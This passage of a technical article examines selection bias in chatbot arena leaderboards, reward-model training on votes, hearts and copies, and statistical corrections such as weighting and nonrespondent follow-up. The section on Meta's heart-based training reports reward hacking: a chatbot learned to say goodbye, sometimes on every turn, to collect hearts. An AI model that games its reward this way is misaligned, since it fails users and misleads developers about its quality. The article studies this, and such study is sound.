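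(βᵢ + log cᵢ) − (βⱼ + log cⱼ)

This is still a difference between two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model fits the distorted votes exactly as well as it would fit undistorted ones. A different set of models, with true scores of βᵢ + log cᵢ and no selective voting, would produce the same votes.

Checking for position bias also can't show whether people vote more readily when they prefer a particular model's answer. On Compar:IA, the answer in the first position won 49.94% of decisive votes. That share would be higher if people who preferred the answer in the first position voted more readily. But each model appears about equally often in both positions, so the share stays near 50% even if people who prefer a particular model's answer vote more readily.

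If one model's supporters are 3% more likely to vote than everyone else, it gains about 5 points, which can change the order near the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes, chosen to have the most effect, changed the top-ranked model. The leaderboards' confidence intervals don't account for selective voting, and they are often wide even without it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that in October 2026 the leading model on Arena's mathematics board could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

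### Voting only when the difference feels large

People may also skip the vote because the two answers seem about equally good. Suppose the difference a user feels is the true gap between the answers plus random noise from a logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve that underlies the Bradley-Terry model. With a true gap of 0.405, she feels a difference above zero, and so prefers the first answer, 60% of the time. If she votes only when the difference is above 1 or below −1, the chances are:

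Vote for the first answer: 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 0.405)) = 35.6%

Vote for the second answer: 1 / (1 + e^(1 + 0.405)) = 19.7%

The first answer gets 35.6 of every 55.3 votes, or about 64%. The rule gives the same result, because 59% of users who prefer the first answer vote, compared with 49% of those who prefer the second. Strong feelings are more common among users who prefer the first answer.

This exaggerates the gap between two models but doesn't reverse it. A true preference of 80% appears as 88%. However high the threshold, the log-odds at most double, so a 60% preference never appears larger than 69%. The distortion is hard to detect. Suppose one model beats a second 60% of the time, and the second beats a third 60% of the time. Both shares appear as 64.4%. From those shares, Bradley-Terry predicts that the first model will get 76.5% of votes against the third, when it actually gets 76.3%.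 An analyst would need hundreds of thousands of votes on that pair to notice the difference.

### What happens to ties

Many arenas offer a tie button, which records votes from some indifferent users who would otherwise not vote. Analysts then have to decide how to count ties. If all the indifferent users in the last example pressed the button, dropping their votes would give 64% again and counting each as half a win would give 58%, so neither method would give 60%.

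The choice can reverse an order. Suppose two models face the same opponent:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Model 1 is ahead if the analyst drops ties and behind if she counts them.

Zilinskas and colleagues kept 137,293 decisive French votes out of about 208,000 reactions on Compar:IA. The other 70,000 or so are ties, reactions in other languages and earlier votes in the same conversation. The paper doesn't report how many are ties or test how dropping them affects the ranking. If 89% of reactions are in French, the same share as for prompts, ties and earlier votes would make up about a quarter of the French reactions.

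Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Voters declared a tie in 35% of battles between unrelated models and 44% of battles between versions of the same model. When voters did choose between two versions, the higher-scoring one won more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicted. With ties dropped, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which would turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. With ties kept, the factor was about 1.2. Bakshi and colleagues think the better of two near-copies is easier to pick out because they differ in only a few details. The data contain only votes, so they can't show whether users also stay silent more often when two answers are nearly the same.

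For a team deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one, direct battles between the two are therefore a better guide than the gap between their leaderboard scores. Llama 3 70B's results against other models implied that it would beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles.

Analysts also need a rule for "both are bad" votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes these votes and counts ties as half wins. The resulting win rates cover only battles in which the voter found at least one answer acceptable.

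### Weighting by the chance of showing a pair

The platform chooses which models to compare and knows the probability it gave each pair. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) weight each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability of showing that pair. They do this because the site showed pairs more often when their results were still uncertain, and they wanted every pair to count equally in the ranking.

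If the Bradley-Terry model fitted perfectly, unequal sampling would affect only the precision of the scores. It matters when no set of scores fits every pair. Suppose voters prefer a new version to the old one 60% of the time, the old version to a rival 75% of the time, and the new version to the rival only 50% of the time. With the rival's rating fixed at 0, the best-fitting ratings are:

| | Each pair shown equally often | New and old shown together ten times as often |
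|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95 | 60 |
| New version | 83 | 119 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 |

The two versions change order even though nobody's preferences have changed. Sargent and colleagues point out that this can happen however many votes there are. Weighting by 1/P restores the first column. The ranking in that column stays the same when the platform adjusts its sampling, but it isn't the only defensible one, since a platform might reasonably give more importance to some opponents.

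Arena still uses weights of this kind. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading models have higher chances, and reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". Arena reported in a July 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the weights are inversely proportional to how often battles appear and widen the confidence intervals.

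The number of votes a pair receives depends on both how often the site shows it and how often users vote when they see it. Suppose a site shows two pairs equally often, but users vote on 10% of battles between the first pair and 5% of those between the second. Weights based on the chance of showing each pair leave the first pair with twice the influence of the second. Weights based on counts of recorded votes give both pairs the same influence, because they also correct for how often people vote on each pair.

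Neither kind of weight corrects for who votes within a pair. Every vote between the old and new models in the earlier example would get the same weight, so the new model would stay at 42.9%. Chiang and colleagues and Sargent and colleagues both assume in their mathematics that a person responds to every pair the platform serves. Arena's claim of unbiased scores therefore holds for the platform's choice of which pairs to show, but not for visitors' choice of whether to vote. The weights also don't apply when visitors pick the models themselves, as they did in 19% of the decisive votes on Compar:IA, because the probability of each pair being chosen is then unknown.

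An AI judge that predicts the preference in every battle can help a little. Sargent and colleagues average the judge's predictions over a large pool of prompts, then use weighted human votes to correct the judge's errors. In the example where the new model truly wins 60% of battles, suppose the judge matches each user's preference 80% of the time. The judge then predicts a win for the new model in 56% of all battles and in 45.7% of those with a vote. Voters prefer the new model in 42.9% of the battles they vote on, so the correction is −2.9 points and the estimate is 53.1% if the judge's predictions get full weight. This is closer to the true 60% than the raw votes are, but a method that assumes everyone votes would give an interval that is too narrow and in the wrong place.

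### The dispute over Chatbot Arena's sampling

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site's records from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that a Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the highest rate for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Google's models received about 19% of the site's data and OpenAI's about 20%.

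LMArena (now called Arena) replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights, or 38.6% in total.

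Showing some models more often than others doesn't bias the scores if the platform correctly weights votes by each pair's chance of being shown, but a model with a tenth as many battles as another has a confidence interval about three times as wide. Unequal exposure also gives some companies far more data on what voters like, which they can use to train models that win votes.

Retiring models is harder to correct, because a retired model has no chance of being compared with a new one, so positivity fails. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated retirement with four invented models and a mix of tasks that changed halfway through. One model usually lost to a rival on the first kind of task and usually beat it on the second. Retiring that model at the halfway point changed the whole ranking,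 because its score then reflected mainly the tasks it was bad at. The invented win rates were extreme, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it did so on the real site. Visitors' prompts there did change, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In its current policy, Arena promises to publish a list of every retired model.

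The sharpest disagreement concerned private tests. Companies could try several unreleased models on the site and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 in early 2025. Here the company selects among whole scores, and its choice depends directly on the outcome. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena answered, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still overstates its model's quality on average.

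LMArena's better argument is that the error fades as new votes arrive after release, because those votes did not affect the choice of which model to publish. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

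## Training reward models on feedback from deployment

Developers also train models on votes, ratings and clicks, so a bias in who gives feedback can affect how the next version behaves. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer. They then train the AI system to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

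### What a weighted loss changes

To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts it until a loss, which measures how badly it predicts the feedback, is as small as possible. For pairwise votes, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(other answer))

R is the reward model's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability of the user's vote. The developer averages this loss over the comparisons that received a vote (S = 1). A weighted loss multiplies each term by 1/P(S = 1 ∣ X, L), where X includes the prompt and L includes the features of both answers. If selection is ignorable and positivity holds, the weighted loss estimates the average loss over all comparisons, with or without a vote.

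The weights change how much each comparison counts, but not which answer the voter preferred. Weighting matters most when the reward model is too simple to fit every case. Suppose a product asks users to compare a long answer with a short one, and half the prompts are about coding and half about travel. The long answer is preferred by 30% of users with coding prompts and 80% of users with travel prompts. Users vote on 9% of coding comparisons and 1% of travel ones, so 90% of the votes are about coding.

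| Predicted share preferring the long answer | Unweighted loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that ignores the topic | 35% | 55% |
| Reward model that uses the topic, coding prompts | 30% | 30% |
| Reward model that uses the topic, travel prompts | 80% | 80% |

The simple reward model can't fit every topic well, so the weights determine which topics it favours. Without weights, it would train the AI system to write short answers to everything. The flexible reward model gives the same predictions with or without weights if it has enough votes on each topic. But a team that averages its scores to compare two versions of the AI system should still draw prompts from all traffic, not just from those that received votes, to get the right mix.

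Reweighting can't correct the bias when a user's decision to vote depends on the preference itself. The reward model then learns log-odds that are off by log(s₁/s₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the voting rates of users with each preference. Bradley-Terry rankings have the same error. When the reward model is used to train the next version of the AI model, the error affects that version too.

### Answers that change during training

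Developers fit a reward model to one model's answers and then use it to score another's. As training continues, the AI system's answers become less like those that people judged. The reward model's scores keep rising, but people may find the answers no better, or worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a problem of the wrong mix of answers and weight each comparison by

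w = [π₁(a) × π₁(b)] / [π₀(a) × π₀(b)]

where π₀(a) is the chance that the original model gives answer a to the prompt, and π₁(a) is the chance that the current one does. If both answers are three times as likely under the current model, the comparison counts nine times as much. The developer can calculate these chances from the two models, so the method needs no new labels. With voluntary votes, each weight should also include the factor 1/P(S = 1 ∣ X, L), because w corrects only for which answers the models write.

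In principle the reward model needs refitting after every training update, but that would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it at intervals. Their method outperformed standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks, although they don't prove that it leads to the best possible model.

Large weights make the estimates less reliable. One term in an upper bound on the reward model's error is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons. If W rises from 1 to 10, keeping that term the same takes 100 times as many comparisons. Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the variance but brings back some bias.

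The weights also require that the original model could have written any answer the current one writes. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every possible text some probability, but that probability can be too small to help in practice. Suppose the original model draws a diagram in one answer in a million, and the current one does so in half of its answers. A log of 10,000 comparisons from the original model contains 20,000 answers, so there is only about a 2% chance that any of them includes a diagram. If none does, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples, and the reward model's scores for diagrams will be guesses based on other kinds of answer until someone judges some diagrams.

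### Users who write the prompts they judge

Even if every user voted, a reward model could mistake a fact about users for a fact about prompts. Besides positivity, which must hold for every relevant combination of user, prompt and answers, learning preferences from logged choices requires two conditions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the user would make whenever she saw that prompt and those answers.
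- **No unmeasured confounding:** nothing missing from the log affects both what a user sees and what she prefers.

An arena that picks its models at random meets the second condition for the answers. But users write their own prompts, and the wording can reveal who they are. Suppose experts prefer the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and novices 20% of the time, however they word the question.

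| Prompts | From experts | From novices | Users preferring the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With technical jargon | 900 | 100 | 74% |
| In plain language | 100 | 900 | 26% |

A reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers will score short answers higher when the prompt contains jargon. This is accurate for the current users, but the preference comes from their expertise rather than the jargon. If novices start pasting in error messages and come to write half of the prompts with jargon, only 50% of the people writing such prompts will want the short answer, while the reward model will still predict 74%. Weighting for missing votes doesn't help, because everyone in the example voted. Giving the reward model each user's expertise would fix the error, as long as the log includes some novices who used jargon.

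A developer can instead pay raters and assign prompts to them at random, so that who judges an answer doesn't depend on the prompt. But the raters may not know what the prompt's author wanted, and they are a selected group too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that OpenAI chose evaluators for their agreement with its researchers' judgments.

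### Copied answers and four hidden groups

Votes and ratings are scarce, so some developers would like to train on behaviour that the server logs anyway, such as copying an answer. But a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may have been satisfied just reading it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ImplicitRM for learning from such data.

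They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to act. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four groups, and the log identifies only the group that meets both. The table gives two explanations for how users could copy 300 of 1,000 similar answers.

| Group | In the log | 60% liked, 50% inclined to act | 50% liked, 60% inclined to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, inclined to act | Copied | 300 | 300 |
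| Liked, not inclined to act | Not copied | 300 | 200 |
| Disliked, inclined to act | Not copied | 200 | 300 |
| Disliked, not inclined to act | Not copied | 200 | 200 |

ImplicitRM uses two estimators, small neural networks on top of a language model that stays fixed. One predicts q, the chance that a user likes the answer, and the other predicts a, the chance that she is inclined to act. Training repeats three steps:

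1. **Predict q and a** for each answer in a batch.
2. **Divide each uncopied answer among the three hidden groups.** The chance that the user liked it is q(1 − a)/(1 − qa), which is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, in the first explanation. Every copied answer counts as liked.
3. **Update both estimators,** treating these chances as fixed. An uncopied answer with a 43% chance of being liked counts as 43% of a liked answer and 57% of a disliked one.

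After training, the first estimator serves as the reward model.

### How well ImplicitRM did in simulation

Wang and colleagues used three public datasets that contain a score for every answer. They counted answers with above-median scores as liked, simulated which answers users copied, and trained reward models on the copies alone. R² measures how much of the variation in the true labels the predictions explain, and a perfect score is 1.

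| R² on the test set | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, uncopied answers count as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Standard propensity weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Standard propensity weighting hardly helped, and on HelpSteer it made the predictions worse. It changes how much each answer counts but still treats every uncopied answer as disliked. Methods that treat uncopied answers as unknown did much better, and ImplicitRM beat the best of them by only 0.03 to 0.05. ImplicitRM also had a larger average absolute error than some of those methods on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

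ImplicitRM helped more when simulated users copied fewer of the answers they liked. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the untreated reward model was about 0.65 when they copied 10% and 0.10 when they copied 90%. A small Qwen model trained with ImplicitRM also scored 0.93 for safety on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 0.84 for one trained with the untreated reward model.

### What the unbiasedness theorem leaves out

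Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. That condition can't be checked from the log, which determines only the product qa. In the example, qa is 0.3 both for q = 0.6 and a = 0.5 and for q = 0.5 and a = 0.6, and step 3 leaves either pair unchanged. The first pair gives 300 + 300 liked answers, so q is 0.6 again, and the second gives 300 + 200, so q is 0.5 again.

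The formulas also treat the two estimators the same way, so nothing in them determines which one represents liking. If q starts at 0.8 and a at 0.5, and each update sets them to the new averages, they settle at about 0.76 and 0.40. Swapping the starting values swaps the results. From the same 300 copies, the developer would conclude that users like 76% of the answers in the first case and 40% in the second. To separate liking from acting, the developer needs outside information, such as responses from a random sample of users asked whether they liked the answers they didn't copy.

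The proof also assumes that, for any given answer, liking it is independent of being inclined to act. The simulation breaks this assumption by treating every user who likes an answer as inclined to act, but only half of those who don't. It then hides some copies at random to reach the chosen copying rate. This violation is harmless because nobody copies an answer they dislike, so the log is the same however often users who dislike an answer are inclined to act.

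A bigger limitation is that every liked answer in the simulation has the same chance of being copied. Wang and colleagues developed ImplicitRM because real users often copy factual answers but rarely copy conversational ones, however much they like them. When they stopped the model from learning how likely users are to act on each answer, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219, which they take as evidence that this likelihood varies between answers. But fixing the likelihood at a wrong value would also lower R², even if it were the same for every answer. The tests are good evidence against treating silence as dislike, but much weaker evidence that ImplicitRM can correct for uneven copying.

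### Meta's training on hearts

Meta has trained versions of its chatbot on the hearts users leave, which it calls "love" reactions. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are associated with users continuing to use the chatbot. They labelled each message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, and fitted a reward model to a million examples. The model's score therefore estimates the probability that a user likes a message multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it leaves a heart, and the researchers didn't try to separate the two. They say hearts are a proxy and that they don't claim to optimise satisfaction directly.

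Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues over-sampled them until they made up 10% of the training data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 but doesn't change which answers score higher. The developer created this outcome-dependent selection, so the factor is known and easy to undo, unlike κ for voluntary ratings.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the heart rate in A/B tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then trained two versions to earn them, giving the heart score a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

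| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (+0.7% to +19%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (+19% to +37%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 prompts. The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

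The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Developers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it is meant to measure. The chatbot could get more hearts by ending conversations, without giving better answers. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

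By contrast, the reward model gave low scores even to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give hearts to an answer that turns them down. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier made little difference, and the team relied on the separate safety score instead.

### Weights that go out of date

When a chatbot says goodbye more often, the meaning of a heart or a rating also changes. Suppose a team corrects its thumbs ratings using a logged variable that records whether an answer closes the conversation. The old version closes conversations when users have finished. After training on feedback, the new version closes half of all conversations, often too early, and users are less likely to rate the answers that end a conversation before they want it to end.

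| | Answers | Good answers | Chance of a rating | Ratings | Good among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, closing | 1,000 | 900 | 4% | 40 | 36 |
| Old version, other | 9,000 | 6,300 | 1% | 90 | 63 |
| New version, closing | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2% | 100 | 60 |
| New version, other | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 50 | 40 |

Quality has fallen from 72% to 70%. Weights of 1/0.02 and 1/0.01 give the correct 70% for the new version. If the team keeps the old weight of 1/0.04 for closing answers and divides by the sum of the weights, it gets

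(60 × 25 + 40 × 100) / (100 × 25 + 50 × 100) = 73%

and concludes that the new version is better. The old weights remain correct for the old ratings, though. A team that pools feedback from several releases should therefore store each answer's version and weight it by the chance of feedback under that version.

Retraining also affects who stays to give feedback. Suppose a product has 100 users who prefer a warm answer to a plain one 70% of the time, and 100 who do so 30% of the time. The warm answer wins 50% of comparisons across all 200 users. The team releases a warmer version, and half of the second group leaves. The warm answer now wins 57% of comparisons among the 150 users who remain, which seems to justify making the next version warmer still. If half of the 50 users left in the second group then leave, the figure rises to 62%, although nobody's taste has changed. Weighting can restore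 the original mix if the team can tell the two groups apart in the log and some of the second group remain. The team also has to decide whether to train for its original users or for those who remain.

At each release, the team therefore needs new estimates of several quantities.

| What to estimate again | Where the new estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| Chance of feedback, given X and L | The new version's log, including answers without feedback |
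| Mix of users and prompts | All traffic since the release |
| Weights for reusing comparisons of old answers | The probability that each model gives those answers |
| Error rates of any AI judge | People's labels on a random sample of new answers |
| How closely the signal tracks satisfaction | A random sample of users, including those who gave no feedback |

The first three need no new labels, so a team can update them soon after a release. The last two require people to judge answers, but even a small sample can help a lot. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine many labels from an AI judge with a few from people. They use the human labels to correct the judge's average error, as Sargent and colleagues do for win rates, but apply the correction to the training loss. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model,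 Xia, Xia and colleagues also weight those answers by a ratio of answer probabilities, much as Ackermann and colleagues do.

They tested this on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using deliberately biased judges that agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. The method did better than simply mixing the two kinds of label. For summaries and dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced the human labellers, so those tests show that the method can recover another model's preferences, but not necessarily people's. The labelled sample must also cover the kinds of answer the new model gives. If volunteers provide its labels, the correction will train their bias into the next version.

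## Checking the weights and collecting the data they lack

If the log includes the cases without feedback, an analyst can test part of a weighting scheme before asking users anything.

### Groups that nobody rated

The analyst starts by counting all cases and recorded cases for every combination of version, L and X that matters. A group may have no recorded cases by chance. If users rate 1% of answers, there is a 37% chance that 100 legal questions will get no ratings, but only a 2% chance that 400 will get none. With 400 unrated answers, it's worth checking whether something prevents ratings, such as a phone layout that hides the rating buttons under long answers.

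If the group has no ratings by chance, the analyst can merge it with a similar one, assuming that the answers in both are about equally good. If users couldn't rate the group's answers, she can exclude it from the target population and say so, or calculate limits on how much it could change the estimate. When the group's 400 answers are part of a log of 10,000, those limits are only 4 percentage points apart.

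### Weighted cases against the full log

The next check is whether the weighted cases resemble the whole log. In the earlier example of votes after refusals, refusals made up 10% of battles but 40% of votes. Weighting brings them back to 10%, and the weights add up to 20,000, the number of battles. Both results are expected because the analyst built the weights from those same counts. Comparing variables she didn't use is more informative. Suppose phones account for 50% of battles, 20% of votes and only 22% of weighted votes. If phone users have different preferences, the analyst needs to include the device in the selection model.

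The analyst should run this check separately for each version and include combinations of variables. Weights can restore the share of refusals and the share of coding prompts but still give the wrong share of refused coding prompts. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches for estimating average treatment effects* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) describes calibration, which changes the weights as little as possible to make chosen totals match. It balances combinations only if she includes them among those totals.

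### Extreme weights and trimming

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise. The effective sample size measures roughly how much:

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The audit of flagged outputs gave the new version 450 reviews with a weight of 1.11 and 190 with a weight of 50. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 475,600. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second shows that the 640 reviews are worth about 210 equally weighted ones. This formula doesn't account for the outcomes or how the team drew the sample. Because the team fixed the number of reviews in each flag group, the estimate's standard error is 1.9 points, about what 280 equally weighted reviews would give.

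The effective sample size can also stay roughly the same when there is a problem, as it did when Dobi and colleagues made their simulated classifier worse. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, and the intervals widened. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also track how many violations the sample contains. If an alert fires, experts review the violations with the most influence on the estimate before the team accepts that the change is real.

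Trimming replaces every weight above some cap with the cap itself. It makes estimates steadier but biases them, as the audit shows:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated quality | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no trimming) | 88.9% | 210 |
| 25 | 86.1% | 231 |
| 10 | 79.1% | 295 |
| 1.11 (all equal) | 48.4% | 640 |

Trimming is a bad idea here. The team set the review chances itself, so the weights of 50 are correct, and they belong to the unflagged outputs, which make up 95% of the total. Zhang and colleagues note that the bias from trimming remains as the sample grows, while the benefit of lower variance disappears.

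Trimming makes more sense when a few estimated weights are huge. Suppose 200 ratings have a weight of 20 and one has a weight of 2,000. That one rating supplies a third of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 9. Capping weights at 100 raises the effective sample size to 187. Little is lost if the estimated 1 in 2,000 chance of rating is mostly noise, but if the estimate is right, the cap removes most of the influence of a large group that hardly ever rates. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models With Time‐Dependent Confounding* warns that trimming can change the target quantity in this way.

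Conventional caps on the weights are too low for feedback logs. Zhang and colleagues mention raising every estimated chance below 1% or 5% to that value, which caps the weights at 100 or 20. Where users rate only 0.6% of answers, as in Cider Chat, either rule would change most of the weights. Capping only the largest 1% of weights avoids this, but it is better to first check the model that produced them. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, found in simulations that misspecified logistic regressions increased both bias and standard errors.

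### Two models instead of one

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with an outcome model. It predicts the outcome for every case in the log, then uses the recorded cases to correct the predictions. For each case it calculates

m + S × (Y − m) / p

where m is the predicted outcome and p is the estimated chance of being recorded, and it averages the results over the whole log. When the logged variables account for selection, the estimate is right if either model is.

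The earlier example, in which 200 of 1,000 users complained, shows how. The users who complained left 10 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, and the others left 15 up and 1 down. True quality was 80%. The wrong models in the table treat all users alike, whether or not they complained.

| Predicted satisfaction (m) | Chance of rating (p) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 25% and 94% | Correct: 20% and 2% | 80% |
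| Correct: 25% and 94% | Wrong: 5.6% for everyone | 80% |
| Wrong: 45% for everyone | Correct: 20% and 2% | 80% |
| Wrong: 45% for everyone | Wrong: 5.6% for everyone | 45% |

If both models are wrong, their errors multiply, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the resulting error can be much larger. A variable missing from the log is missing from both models, so using two doesn't protect against this. In the earlier variation where complaints didn't fully explain who rated, the doubly robust estimator gives the same wrong answer as weighting, 65%.

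### What the checks can't detect

An estimate can pass every check and still be far from the truth. In the first example of outcome-dependent selection, weighting by topic gave 48% when the true figure was 80%. That estimate would pass them all, because both topics had ratings, no weight was above 67, and the effective sample size was a reasonable 52 out of 110.

The checks compare only logged variables, so they can't show that selection is ignorable. If the selection model omits a relevant variable, weighting may even increase the bias. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* found this in some of its simulations of studies that use genetic variants as instruments.

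### How uneven would voting have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly selection would have to depend on the outcome to change a decision. In the earlier vote between two models, the new one received 43% of the votes, or odds of 0.75. Dividing those odds by s₁/s₀ gives the true odds, where s₁ is the chance that a user who prefers the new model votes and s₀ is the same chance for a user who prefers the old one.

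| Chance that the new model's supporters vote, relative to the old model's (s₁/s₀) | True share preferring the new model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 27% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |

The true majority favours the new model whenever the ratio is below about 0.75. Resentment of a change could easily make the old model's supporters that much more likely to vote, so a release decision shouldn't rest on this result. If the new model had received only 20% of the votes, the ratio would have to be below 0.25 for the true majority to favour it, which is harder to believe.

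Outcomes that can take many values, such as test scores or the time a task takes, need a more general method. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities of sample selection* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) explains one that Aronow and Lee published in 2013. The analyst assumes that nobody's chance of selection is more than γ times anybody else's. The highest possible average comes from giving every score above some threshold γ times the weight of every score below it, and the lowest comes from doing the reverse.

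They applied it to 847 Aymara students, members of an Indigenous minority in Chile, who averaged 502 points on the mathematics test for university admission. With γ = 9, the average would be between 410 and 591 if all Aymara students had taken the test. Assuming that scores are spread symmetrically around their average narrows this range to between 426 and 578. Thumbs ratings have only two values, so assumptions of this kind are rarely plausible for them.

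### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who can't justify any limit on the ratio can still use worst-case bounds, like those for the flagged reviews. The width of the range between the bounds is the share of missing outcomes multiplied by the difference between their highest and lowest possible values. When comparing two versions, the width of the range for their difference is the sum of the widths for each version.

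If 5% of users rate, the range for one version is 95 points wide and the range for the difference is 190 points wide, which gives almost no information. In a user experiment where 90% of each group answers the final survey, the range for the difference is only 20 points wide. More participants wouldn't narrow it. In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes in Randomized Experiments*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) made a simulated experiment 100 times larger. The confidence intervals shrank, but the worst-case range stayed just as wide.

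### Asking a random few of the silent users

In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who hadn't returned a postal questionnaire. Official statisticians still do this. According to NORC, an American survey organisation, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey tries post and telephone first, then selects a subsample of the households that still haven't responded. Subsampling matters because chasing a large business gets more expensive with nearly every attempt, as Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel describe in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*.

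Suppose 10,000 people use a new version once each, and 500 of them (5%) rate it. Of those, 26% are satisfied. The team contacts a random 475 of the 9,500 silent users. If all of them answer and 66% are satisfied, overall satisfaction is

0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × 66% = 64%

This doesn't require assuming that users who didn't rate resemble those who did. It also shows that about 2% of satisfied users rated, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones, so dissatisfied users were five times as likely to rate. The team could use that ratio in a sensitivity analysis of later ratings, until a new version changes it.

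Some people will ignore the follow-up as well. If only 60% answer and 66% of those are satisfied, worst-case bounds for the rest give:

Lowest: 0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × (0.6 × 66% + 0.4 × 0%) = 39%

Highest: 0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × (0.6 × 66% + 0.4 × 100%) = 77%

That is still enough to show that the raw 26% is misleading. Contacting ten times as many people at the same response rate would leave the range 38 points wide, but raising the response rate to 80% would halve it. A team with a fixed budget may therefore do better to contact fewer people and put more effort into getting a response from each.

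Coppock and colleagues tested the method in an experiment in which 1,980 people read one of two articles about political division. Ten days later, 536 of them didn't complete a second survey. The researchers chose 100 of these at random and offered them $4 instead of $1, and 72 answered. Their answers narrowed the worst-case range for the difference between the articles, measured on a seven-point scale of how divided people thought the country was. The range had been −1.54 to 1.71 and became −0.34 to 0.57, which still included zero.

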